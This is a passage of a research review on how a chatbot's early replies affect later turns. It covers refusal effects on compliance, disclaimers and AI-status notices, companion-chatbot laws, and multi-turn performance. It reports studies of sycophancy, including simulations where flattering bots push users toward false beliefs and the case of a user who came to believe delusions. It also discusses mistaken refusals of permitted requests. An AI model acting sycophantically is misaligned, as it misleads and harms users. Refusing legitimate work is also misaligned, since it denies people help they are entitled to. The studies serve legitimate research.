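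| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 points |

The last column comes from a separate run with slightly different baselines.

After the larger version, compliance rose by 36.5 points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the two models had complied about equally often when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 sol became less so. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be chance. An opening refusal can therefore change how often a model complies later, but the direction of the change depends on the model. A company that finds that early refusals make one model more cautious could be wrong to expect the same of another.

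Asking for a larger version first may make the final request look modest by comparison, apart from any effect of the refusal itself. An unrelated first request removes most of that contrast. After models refused the unrelated request, compliance still rose by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and fell by 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5, so models also differ in how they respond to having just refused something. Compliance was higher on every model after a refusal of the larger version than after a refusal of the unrelated request, though the difference could be chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 sol.

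The harmless question had the most consistent effect. It lowered compliance on all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points, although compliance on two of them was already so low that the drop could be due to chance. This suggests that some of the refusal effects may not be specific to refusals. Haiku 4.5 almost never complied after either an unrelated refusal or a harmless question, so its drop may come from having any earlier turn at all. On Opus 5, a harmless question lowered compliance but a refusal raised it, so the refusal itself seems to matter there.

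The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Jordan compares refusals with asking directly, which suits someone who wants to know whether an earlier turn changes the answer. But a developer rewriting a first reply needs to compare two openings. All nine models complied more often after the larger version than after the harmless question, although the difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro was only one point. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the reply, because the user's first message changes too.

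The result for Opus 5 needs another qualification, because the judges scored only 57.5% of its replies to the larger version as outright refusals. Some of the others already contained much of the requested content, and a model that has given part of an answer may stick to it, which is a different effect from reacting to a refusal. When Jordan counted only outright refusals and compared each request with itself, the increase was still 27 or 34 points, depending on how the repetitions were weighted.

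### Requests for something usable

Opinions about airlines have little to do with most safety concerns, so Jordan ran a second test on six of the models. It used requests from public test collections that each model refused only some of the time. Most of the requests were for something the user could use, such as instructions or code. None came from the most harmful group.

An earlier refusal did not significantly raise compliance on any of the six models. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly, but this could be chance, since there were only 30 requests. When Jordan counted only conversations where the model had refused the first request, compliance fell by 16.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 28.0 points on Gemini 3 Flash.

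The increase on Opus 5 in the main experiment is therefore no evidence that an early refusal makes a model careless with dangerous requests. The second test fits better with the idea that a refusal helps keep later replies safe, at least on some models. Jordan also cites an earlier experiment in which adding invented refusals to the context made attacks less successful. Early refusals therefore probably cause part of the difference that Singhania and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much.

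Refusals also seemed to depend more on the usable material than on the subject. Jordan took 265 requests that the models had sometimes refused and checked whether they would explain the same topic in general terms. In 263 cases, they did so every time. A first reply could often give such an explanation and state plainly what it leaves out. This would keep much of what people like about partial compliance without hiding the refusal.

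Jordan's conversations ended with the second reply, so they can't show whether the effect of a refusal lasts until the sixth. The experiment also didn't test whether a refusal in the fifth turn would change the sixth reply just as much. If it would, a refusal would affect later replies wherever it occurred, and the opening would matter only because more replies come after it. The results are for the versions that the companies were running in August 2026, and the main experiment used one type of request in English.

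### Correcting a mistaken refusal

The argument's fifth premise is that a bad start is hard to repair. A mistaken refusal is a good test of this because most people who stay ask again. If the model becomes more reluctant after refusing, the person has to overcome the first refusal as well as the original misunderstanding. If it becomes less reluctant, the second attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first was. None of these experiments tested an honest clarification, such as the man with the alcohol story explaining that he hadn't wanted medical advice.

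Repeating the same refusal is unlikely to help. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that word-for-word repetition leads to an "interactional dead end", in which the chatbot doesn't change its position and the user escalates or stops. The paper recommends following a refusal with an attempt at repair, for instance by acknowledging the person's point of view and suggesting a constructive next step.

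A model could also avoid some mistaken refusals by asking a question first. Users in Tang and colleagues' interviews wanted the system to check what they meant before refusing. The professionals pointed out that clinicians already do this when a patient mentions suicide. They ask whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out, and respond accordingly. Asking a question avoids putting a refusal in the context and gives the person a reason to write back. It also gives someone with bad intentions a chance to lie, so it would suit an ambiguous remark about alcohol better than a request for a weapon.

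## Disclaimers and notices that the speaker is an AI

A chatbot can answer a risky question with a warning instead of refusing. The warning may be a disclaimer, which states the system's limits ("I'm not a doctor, so check this dose with a pharmacist"), or an AI-status notice ("You're talking to an AI, not a person"). The two address different mistakes. For example, a man who knows he is talking to a program may still believe whatever it tells him about his tablets, while a lonely woman may feel that it cares about her even if she doubts its advice.

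A company can give either warning once at the start or repeat it later. It can also choose whether to include the warning in the model's context. A disclaimer in the first reply is included and could influence later replies, but a banner above the chat normally isn't.

### Partners labelled human or AI

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 university students in Germany. The students answered questions in a text chat for about 15 minutes, reading their partner's answer to each question after giving their own. Some made small talk, while others had "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory.

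The partners' answers were prepared in advance. Half came from students who had answered the same questions in a laboratory, and half came from PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had asked to invent six fictional students. At the end, participants rated on a nine-point scale how close they felt to their partner.

In the first experiment, all participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85), but after small talk the difference was not significant. The AI's answers in deep talk contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants disclosed more in return.

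In the second experiment, the researchers told another group before the chat that they would be talking to an AI, although about half were reading a human's answers. Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label. Both groups read the same answers, so the label must have caused the difference. People also wrote less to a partner labelled as AI (182 words compared with 198), but what they wrote was about as personal.

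The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than the evidence. By a rough calculation from the published averages, both kinds of partner scored about 3.7 under the AI label, so the AI's lead disappeared. But the test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so the disappearance could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that an AI label makes people feel somewhat less close to whoever wrote the answers.

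People still bonded with partners labelled as AI. Closeness rose by 1.03 points during the AI-labelled chats and by 1.21 points during the others. After 15 minutes, participants felt 0.45 points less close to partners labelled as AI. More than half of that gap seems to have existed before the personal questions began, when participants had only exchanged names, home towns and subjects of study.

A much smaller experiment points in a similar direction. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, a paper by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues. Each of the 22 participants talked to two identical chatbots, in random order, about subjects such as health, work and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human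 research assistant called Sam.

People wrote more to Sam than to D12 and found the conversation with Sam more comforting, but they did not trust Sam significantly more. They rated D12 slightly friendlier and gave it more emotional answers. Most participants suspected both were chatbots, so the introduction seems to have affected even people who didn't believe it. However, everyone saw both introductions, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and behaved accordingly.

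These results don't transfer easily to a real notice. Both experiments compared people told that their partner was a machine with people told that it was human, whereas people who open a chatbot app usually know that they are talking to a machine. They learn nothing new from a notice, so its effect could be much smaller than 0.45 points. But if an introduction can influence people who don't believe it, a reminder might influence people who already know.

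People who feel less close to a chatbot may be less likely to depend on it, but if they also write less, its advice may be worse.

### A field experiment on sales calls

In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) tested how a chatbot notice affected real purchase decisions. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a scripted sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

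The customers who hung up did not account for the result. Those who stayed on the line were curt, had shorter calls and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The bot's competence had not changed, so Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines. Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly. Far more people have used AI now than in 2019, so the effect is probably smaller.

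The experiment also varied when customers learned about the bot. Some learned at the beginning, some after the conversation, some after they had bought something, and some not at all, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. Luo and colleagues report that late disclosure reduced the damage to sales.

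The experiment is evidence that timing matters, but the reason is fairly obvious. A notice can't make the customer curt if it comes after the conversation, or prevent a purchase if it comes after the sale. Late disclosure solves a problem for the company, but the customer finds out too late to act on the information. Similarly, if a chatbot user asks one question, takes the advice and leaves, only a warning in or before the first reply can reach her in time. The experiment can't show whether a notice works better in the first message of a longer chat than in the fifth.

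The study also can't show whether the notice protected the financial services company's customers, because some may have avoided a product they didn't need while others may have missed a good one.

### A disclaimer that changed little

Companies often use very general disclaimers. ChatGPT, for instance, has displayed the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation about it between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Half first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might be poor.

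The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered their ratings of its objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

One explanation is that many participants ignored the warning, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data. But the disclaimer also had no significant effect among those who passed. The warning may have been too vague to act on. Greussing and colleagues cite research in which specific warnings about misinformation worked better than general ones. Unlike "I can make mistakes," which applies equally to every sentence, a warning such as "This dose may be too high for someone with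 kidney disease" gives the reader something specific to check.

The study tested a mild case, in which participants only read someone else's chat about a subject that was neither urgent nor very worrying. Everything the chatbot said was also correct, so a disclaimer that lowered participants' trust would have made them less accurate. A useful disclaimer would make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, and an experiment can measure this only if it includes both.

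In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same sunscreen information either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it came from the scientist. So people adjust their trust according to who is speaking, even though the warning about data quality had little effect on them. But a scientist is a demanding comparison, and a notice in a chatbot app doesn't give the user any comparison.

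### Medical disclaimers in newer models

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models include disclaimers when answering medical questions. They put 500 commonly searched questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

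The share of medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included none. The 2022 figure is an unreliable baseline because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even that model did not consistently warn people about the riskiest medical questions. It added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be deadly.

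The researchers also showed models X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of its answers about the other images. Even if the other three 2025 models added none, a simple average across the four would be around 10%.

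Other researchers have found far more warnings in models of about the same age, largely because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues included such advice when they tested models on 227 real questions from patients (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked models about low back pain and counted statements such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" (*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

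| Study | Models | What counted | Share of text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Four released in 2025 | Statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Four in use in July 2025 | Advice to see a medical professional | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten in use in November 2025 | General medical disclaimer, including advice to consult a doctor | 82.8% |

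Newer models seem to have largely replaced the disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" with advice to see one. This may be an improvement, since a referral tells the patient what to do next. The models that Reis and colleagues tested also gave more urgent referrals in more serious cases. But three of the four gave explicit or urgent advice to see a professional in nearly nine out of ten answers, even though a third of the questions described problems that people could at first handle themselves. People who are told to see a doctor about every minor problem may start to ignore the advice.

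Disclaimer rates can differ widely even between studies that define disclaimers similarly. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which examines answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues, who use a similar definition, found rates as low as 1 to 2% for late-2024 versions of the same model on chest X-rays and skin photographs. The wording of the question and the version of the model could both make a large difference. Across the models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found disclaimers in only 28% of answers about images, though this was based on just five cases.

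Disclaimers also don't necessarily appear where they are most needed. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that contained a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have given patients little indication of danger.

All of these counts come from model outputs, so they can't show whether patients read the warnings or were safer because of them. They also mostly describe answers to a single question, which makes them informative about opening turns, but a model that warns a patient in its first reply may not do so again in its tenth.

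### The law in New York and California

Lawmakers in New York and California have regulated companion chatbots, which are systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user, without waiting for better evidence. New York's rules come from the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which created Article 47 of the state's business law. California's come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243.

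| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Every user, at the beginning of an interaction, though once a day is enough | Users the company knows are minors, and anyone else if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
| Repeated notice | Every user, at least every three hours of continuing use | Known minors, at least every three hours by default, with a reminder to take a break |
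| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services, a safeguard that can fail late in a conversation. California makes companies disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. This disclosure is closer to a disclaimer than to a notice that the speaker is an AI.

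New York's statute requires an AI companion to show a notice at the start of a five-hour conversation and another after three hours. Someone who has 20 ten-minute chats in one day may see only one notice, although those chats also total more than three hours. The statute doesn't define how long a break must be before an interaction stops being "continuing".

The California rule for adults is vaguer. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable person test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. An adult who knows her companion is an AI therefore has no clear right to a reminder, even if she becomes deeply attached.

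Both states considered stricter rules. According to a California State Assembly document, a 2025 draft of SB 243 required notices at the start and every three hours for all users. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have required a message in large capitals telling users that the companion was a computer program and could not feel human emotion. The law that passed leaves the wording to companies. The abandoned message might have done more to counter the belief that a chatbot cares, because a user can know that it isn't human and still think it has feelings.

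New York's rules took effect on 5 November 2025. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). California's SB 243 and Hawaii's law were also in effect by then, and the other nine were due to start in 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

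New York has also gone further. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law in October 2026, effective 1 January 2027, which bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with minors. Its twelve restricted categories also cover simulated emotions and flattery, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. Under a rule that requires only a notice, a companion chatbot could state that it is a program and write five minutes later that it has been miserable without its user.

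U.S. senators from both parties have proposed national rules. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots for minors in July.

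### Reminding people who are lonely

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders that a chatbot is an AI can hurt isolated users. For example, a widower might talk to an AI companion every evening because nobody else calls. He already knows it is an AI, so a reminder doesn't correct a false belief. But it may draw his attention to being alone just when the conversation was making him feel better, which could be especially dangerous if he is also thinking about suicide.

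Supporters of the reminders reply that people can become attached to a companion even when they know it is an AI. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that these users still start to treat the companion as a human and react to it emotionally, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. The state's announcement of the rules, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use". A reminder could therefore be useful as a pause even for users who already know they are talking to an AI.

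The labelling experiments give each side some support. People felt less close to a partner labelled as AI, which is what Bores wants but is a loss for someone with few other sources of comfort. Warren-Smith and colleagues' participants found the chatbot less comforting when it had a machine's name, even though most of them suspected that both partners were machines. That fits the worry about the widower, who also already knows the truth. But neither experiment tested people like him. Kleinert and colleagues excluded students with mental health problems, and their participants talked to a stranger for 15 minutes.

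Which side is right depends on what happens after the reminder. The interruption helps the widower if he closes the app and phones his sister, but if he sits in silence instead, it has only taken away his company. A reminder that also suggested contacting someone might do better than a bare statement that he isn't talking to a human, though a person with nobody to contact could find that painful too.

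None of these experiments compared a single notice with repeated ones, so they can't justify an interval of three hours over one hour or one day. Repeating the notice might help people who missed it the first time, as many participants in Greussing and colleagues' study seem to have done. But people might also get used to dismissing it without reading it. A company could test this by randomly assigning adult users to either a notice at the start only or the same notice with later reminders, then measuring loneliness, time on the app and contact with other people over several months.

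The two kinds of notice reach different people. A notice at the start reaches everyone, including those who leave after one message and were never likely to become attached, while a three-hour reminder reaches only those who stay that long. This much smaller group probably contains a larger share of the people whom Bores wants to protect, and also of those whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear the reminder will hurt.

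## Early agreement, commitment and sycophancy

Suppose a user opens a chat by writing that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the chatbot replies that it does sound deliberate. This reply stays in the context, so the chatbot may still defend the same view five turns later. The agreement may also please and encourage the user, even if he knows he is talking to an AI, so he may spend those turns working on a complaint instead of asking what else could explain the delay.

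### Two ways for a mistake to persist

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the cost of accuracy or the user's interests. Commitment is a model's tendency to stick to an answer that is already in its context. When a user disputes a correct answer, sycophancy pushes the model to give in, while commitment counteracts that pressure. But if the first answer was sycophantic, both make the model less likely to correct the mistake.

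A model that changes its answer isn't always being sycophantic. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, uses the example of the missed deadline to separate three cases. A model that has said there is no proof of intent should not reverse itself because the user writes, "I need you to take my side". It should reverse itself if he produces a message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. A model that calls the delay deliberate from the start, because the user is the team leader and must know best, has failed before the user has applied any pressure. *FIGS* also scores empathy separately, because a model can acknowledge the user's frustration without accepting his accusation.

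### Talking a model out of its answer

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) measured commitment in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Ni recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time, then asked the questions again with a short note that another participant had chosen a particular answer. In some runs, the model saw its earlier reasoning and answer before the note, and in others it saw the same text labeled as another participant's.

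| What the model saw before the note | Correct answers lost after a wrong note | Wrong answers fixed after a correct note |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Its own reasoning and answer | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| The same text, attributed to someone else | 1.0% | 44.8% |

Seeing its own reasoning made the model much harder to talk out of a correct answer, but also much harder to correct. Part of this resistance to correction did not depend on the note, since even without one the model fixed only 8.5% of its wrong answers when it saw its earlier reasoning, compared with 21.4% when it started afresh. After adjusting for this difference, Ni finds that seeing the earlier reasoning reduced the benefit of a correct note by about 40 percentage points.

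The earlier text protected correct answers about equally well when the model saw it as someone else's work. Most of this protection therefore seems to come from having a worked answer in the context, whoever wrote it, and not from the model's loyalty to its own opinions, as the word "commitment" may suggest. A user who pastes in a friend's mistaken reasoning might create a similar problem.

Ni's results support the argument's fifth premise, that later repair is harder than a good start, when the repair is an assertion without reasons. When the note also explained why the right answer was right, the model fixed 71.4% of its mistakes with its earlier reasoning included and 95.0% without it. After the same adjustment, that difference was no longer statistically reliable. A user who gives reasons therefore has a good chance of correcting an early mistake, but many users won't know the reasons.

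The experiment tested one model with extended reasoning switched off, and the correction came straight after the mistake. The experiment can't show whether an answer from the first turn is harder to correct than one from the sixth.

### Answers given too early

People often leave out important details at first and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models cope with this. They split each of 600 tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems.

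In one of the maths problems, the user starts by asking how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three.

The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, performance was 39% lower when the model got the information bit by bit than when it got the full task at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the way the task was reworded wasn't the main cause of the drop. The models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled.

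Premature answers may be one cause. In the code and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models did better when they waited that long. Each conversation received the score of its best attempt, as the researchers explain in the 2026 version of the paper, so models that answered early had more chances to score well but still did worse.

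The timing of the answers wasn't random, though. Some tasks may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve, in which case waiting wouldn't help as much as the scores suggest. Another of the paper's tests gives better evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores. The simulated user went through the usual conversation, then repeated all the information in one last message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this test, compared with 90.9 when it received the information as a list with no conversation before it. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 66.5 and 84.4. The last message contained everything the models needed, so the earlier turns must have made them worse at using it. Repeating the information did help GPT-4o, which scored only 59.1 without the final message.

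This comparison is evidence that the earlier conversation as a whole causes the problem, not the first reply in particular. But two other findings suggest that the opening matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when the task was spread over just two turns. And models summarizing documents that arrived over several turns relied too much on the first and last turns and neglected the middle. If that is typical, the first turn has more influence than the third or fourth, but so does the most recent one.

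Laban and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and still found accuracy drops of up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. When a conversation has gone wrong, the team recommends that users ask for a summary of their requests and take it to a new chat, which removes the bad answers from the context.

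The effect also isn't inevitable. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to imitate in conversation the answers they would have given with all the information at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering and found that they generally did worse in conversations too, though at least one model kept nearly all its performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what users want. If so, a clarifying question in the first reply would prevent much of the drop in performance.

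A conversation can go wrong even after a correct first answer. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users asked for a series of changes to a program over eight turns. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct before. For five of the six models, the largest losses came in turn 2 or 3 and were not caused by a bad first reply. Later turns rarely restored the lost behaviour.

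These tasks have little to do with safety, but the same pattern could be dangerous in a medical chat. If a woman mentions her liver disease only after a chatbot has told her how many painkillers she can take, the chatbot may stick to that number instead of lowering it.

### Talking to a friend or an expert

The framing of a conversation can also affect how readily a model agrees. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, pairs of opposite opinions, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model with a stable preference should agree with at most one opinion in each pair. In the main instruction, Buchan told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should share its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis".

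Under a casual instruction, the model agreed with whichever opinion the user stated 93% of the time, on average across seven topics. Agreement fell to 5% with a neutral instruction and to 2% when the instruction described the model as an expert giving an honest assessment. Buchan had chosen these topics because the model agreed with both sides under the casual instruction, so the 93% figure is higher than it would be for opinions in general. But this selection can't plausibly explain such a large drop.

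Less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. A model that answers "no" to both opinions about cats and dogs may just be declining to take sides. Even with the casual instruction, the model agreed less than 6% of the time when users stated obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The risk is probably greatest for questions without a textbook answer, such as whether a colleague is malicious or a husband is hiding something.

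The instruction was in the same message as the opinion, so the experiment can't show how long the instruction's effect lasts. If a user starts a chat with "talk to me like a friend", the effect of that request may persist, or it may fade as more text separates it from the latest message.

### When order matters

An early agreement could affect the user more than a late one, but this doesn't follow from its being early. Suppose the team leader starts out thinking that the odds are 1 to 4 that his colleague missed the deadline on purpose, which is a probability of 20%. He then learns two facts. The colleague complained about the project a week earlier, which is three times as likely if the delay was deliberate. The colleague was also overloaded with other work, which is half as likely if it was deliberate. These numbers, 3 and 1/2, are called likelihood ratios. To update his odds, he multiplies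 them by each ratio:

1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/8

If he learns about the complaint first, his odds rise to 3 to 4 and then fall to 3 to 8. If he learns about the workload first, they fall to 1 to 8 and then rise to 3 to 8. Either way, his final probability is about 27%.

The same calculation applies to a chatbot's agreement. If the chatbot would agree with him as readily when he was wrong as when he was right, as Llama-3-8B did about cats and dogs, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his odds. If he mistakes it for good evidence and multiplies his odds by 3, they will be three times too high, whether the chatbot agreed in the first turn or the sixth.

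The order of the information matters only if the first piece changes what happens next. After hearing about the complaint, the team leader may never ask about the workload, or may dismiss it as an excuse. He may also send an angry email while the odds are still 3 to 4. Likewise, an early agreement matters more than a later one only if it changes what he asks or does next, or how he or the chatbot answers later.

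In Ni's experiment, the effect of misleading advice depended on where it appeared in the prompt. On questions that the model otherwise got right about 99% of the time, advice with a false argument caused errors in 67.2% of cases when it came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the answer options. Without the argument, the advice caused more errors when it came after the options. An early argument may affect how the model reads the question, while a bare claim may work best when the model reads it last. Ni tested positions within one message, so the pattern may not hold across turns.

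### A feedback loop in simulation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user whose early beliefs do change what she hears later. She is trying to work out which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

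1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The bot collects two facts, each of which may point either way.
3. The bot mentions one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random, while a sycophantic reply picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief correctly, except that she assumes the bot is impartial.

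In the main simulation, each fact has a likelihood ratio of 3/2. If the user says vaccines are dangerous and the bot agrees, her belief in the danger rises from 50% to 60%. This makes her more likely to say the same thing again, and the bot more likely to produce another supporting fact.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Hardly any users became at least 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial bot, but half did with a bot that was sycophantic in every round. A bot that made up facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one at every level tested, so the feedback loop does harm beyond that of the false facts.

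Chandra and colleagues write that with a fully sycophantic bot, the user's final belief depends on the opinion she expressed first. In their model she can still change her mind, because she states a new opinion in each round. Calculated from their settings, the chance that she ends up convinced of her first opinion is about 74%. If the bot contradicts her in the first round and agrees with everything after that, the chance falls by 48 percentage points, to about 26%. If it contradicts her only in the sixth round, the chance that she ends up convinced of the opinion she has just stated falls by about 18 points on average. By then her belief has usually moved to one side, and one reply is less likely to reverse it.

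In this model, the first reply matters more than the sixth, which is consistent with the claim about opening turns. The difference comes entirely from the feedback loop, since with the bot that makes up facts at random, changing one reply would change the user's final odds by the same factor in any round.

But real conversations differ from the simulation in ways that probably weaken this effect. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that current models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, not always. Real users may start with firmer beliefs and can hear other opinions outside the chat. The simulation's first round is also when the subject first comes up, which in a real conversation may be long after the first turn. The paper describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who started using a chatbot for office tasks and only weeks later came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Better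 replies to his first office questions would not have helped him.

Chandra and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. A bot limited to true facts misled fewer users, but could still mislead some by choosing which facts to mention. Warning users that the bot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem without eliminating it, which is another reason not to expect too much from a disclaimer.

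### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a similar process and then test it on people. In their model, the user forms a hypothesis from what he has seen so far and tells the AI about it. A sycophantic AI gives him an example that it selects as if his hypothesis were true. He takes it for an ordinary example and updates his belief. Averaged over all the hypotheses that users might have and all the examples they might get, the result is

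E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what the user had seen before, and d₁ is the AI's example. The AI picks its examples using the same mix of hypotheses that users already hold, so the updates cancel out. As a group, users are no closer to the truth than before. But each user who keeps getting examples that fit his own hypothesis becomes more confident in it.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct. An AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then provided the next sequence. For someone who had guessed "increasing by two", a confirming agent might offer 8-10-12, while a disconfirming one might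 offer 2-8-14, which also fits the real rule.

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

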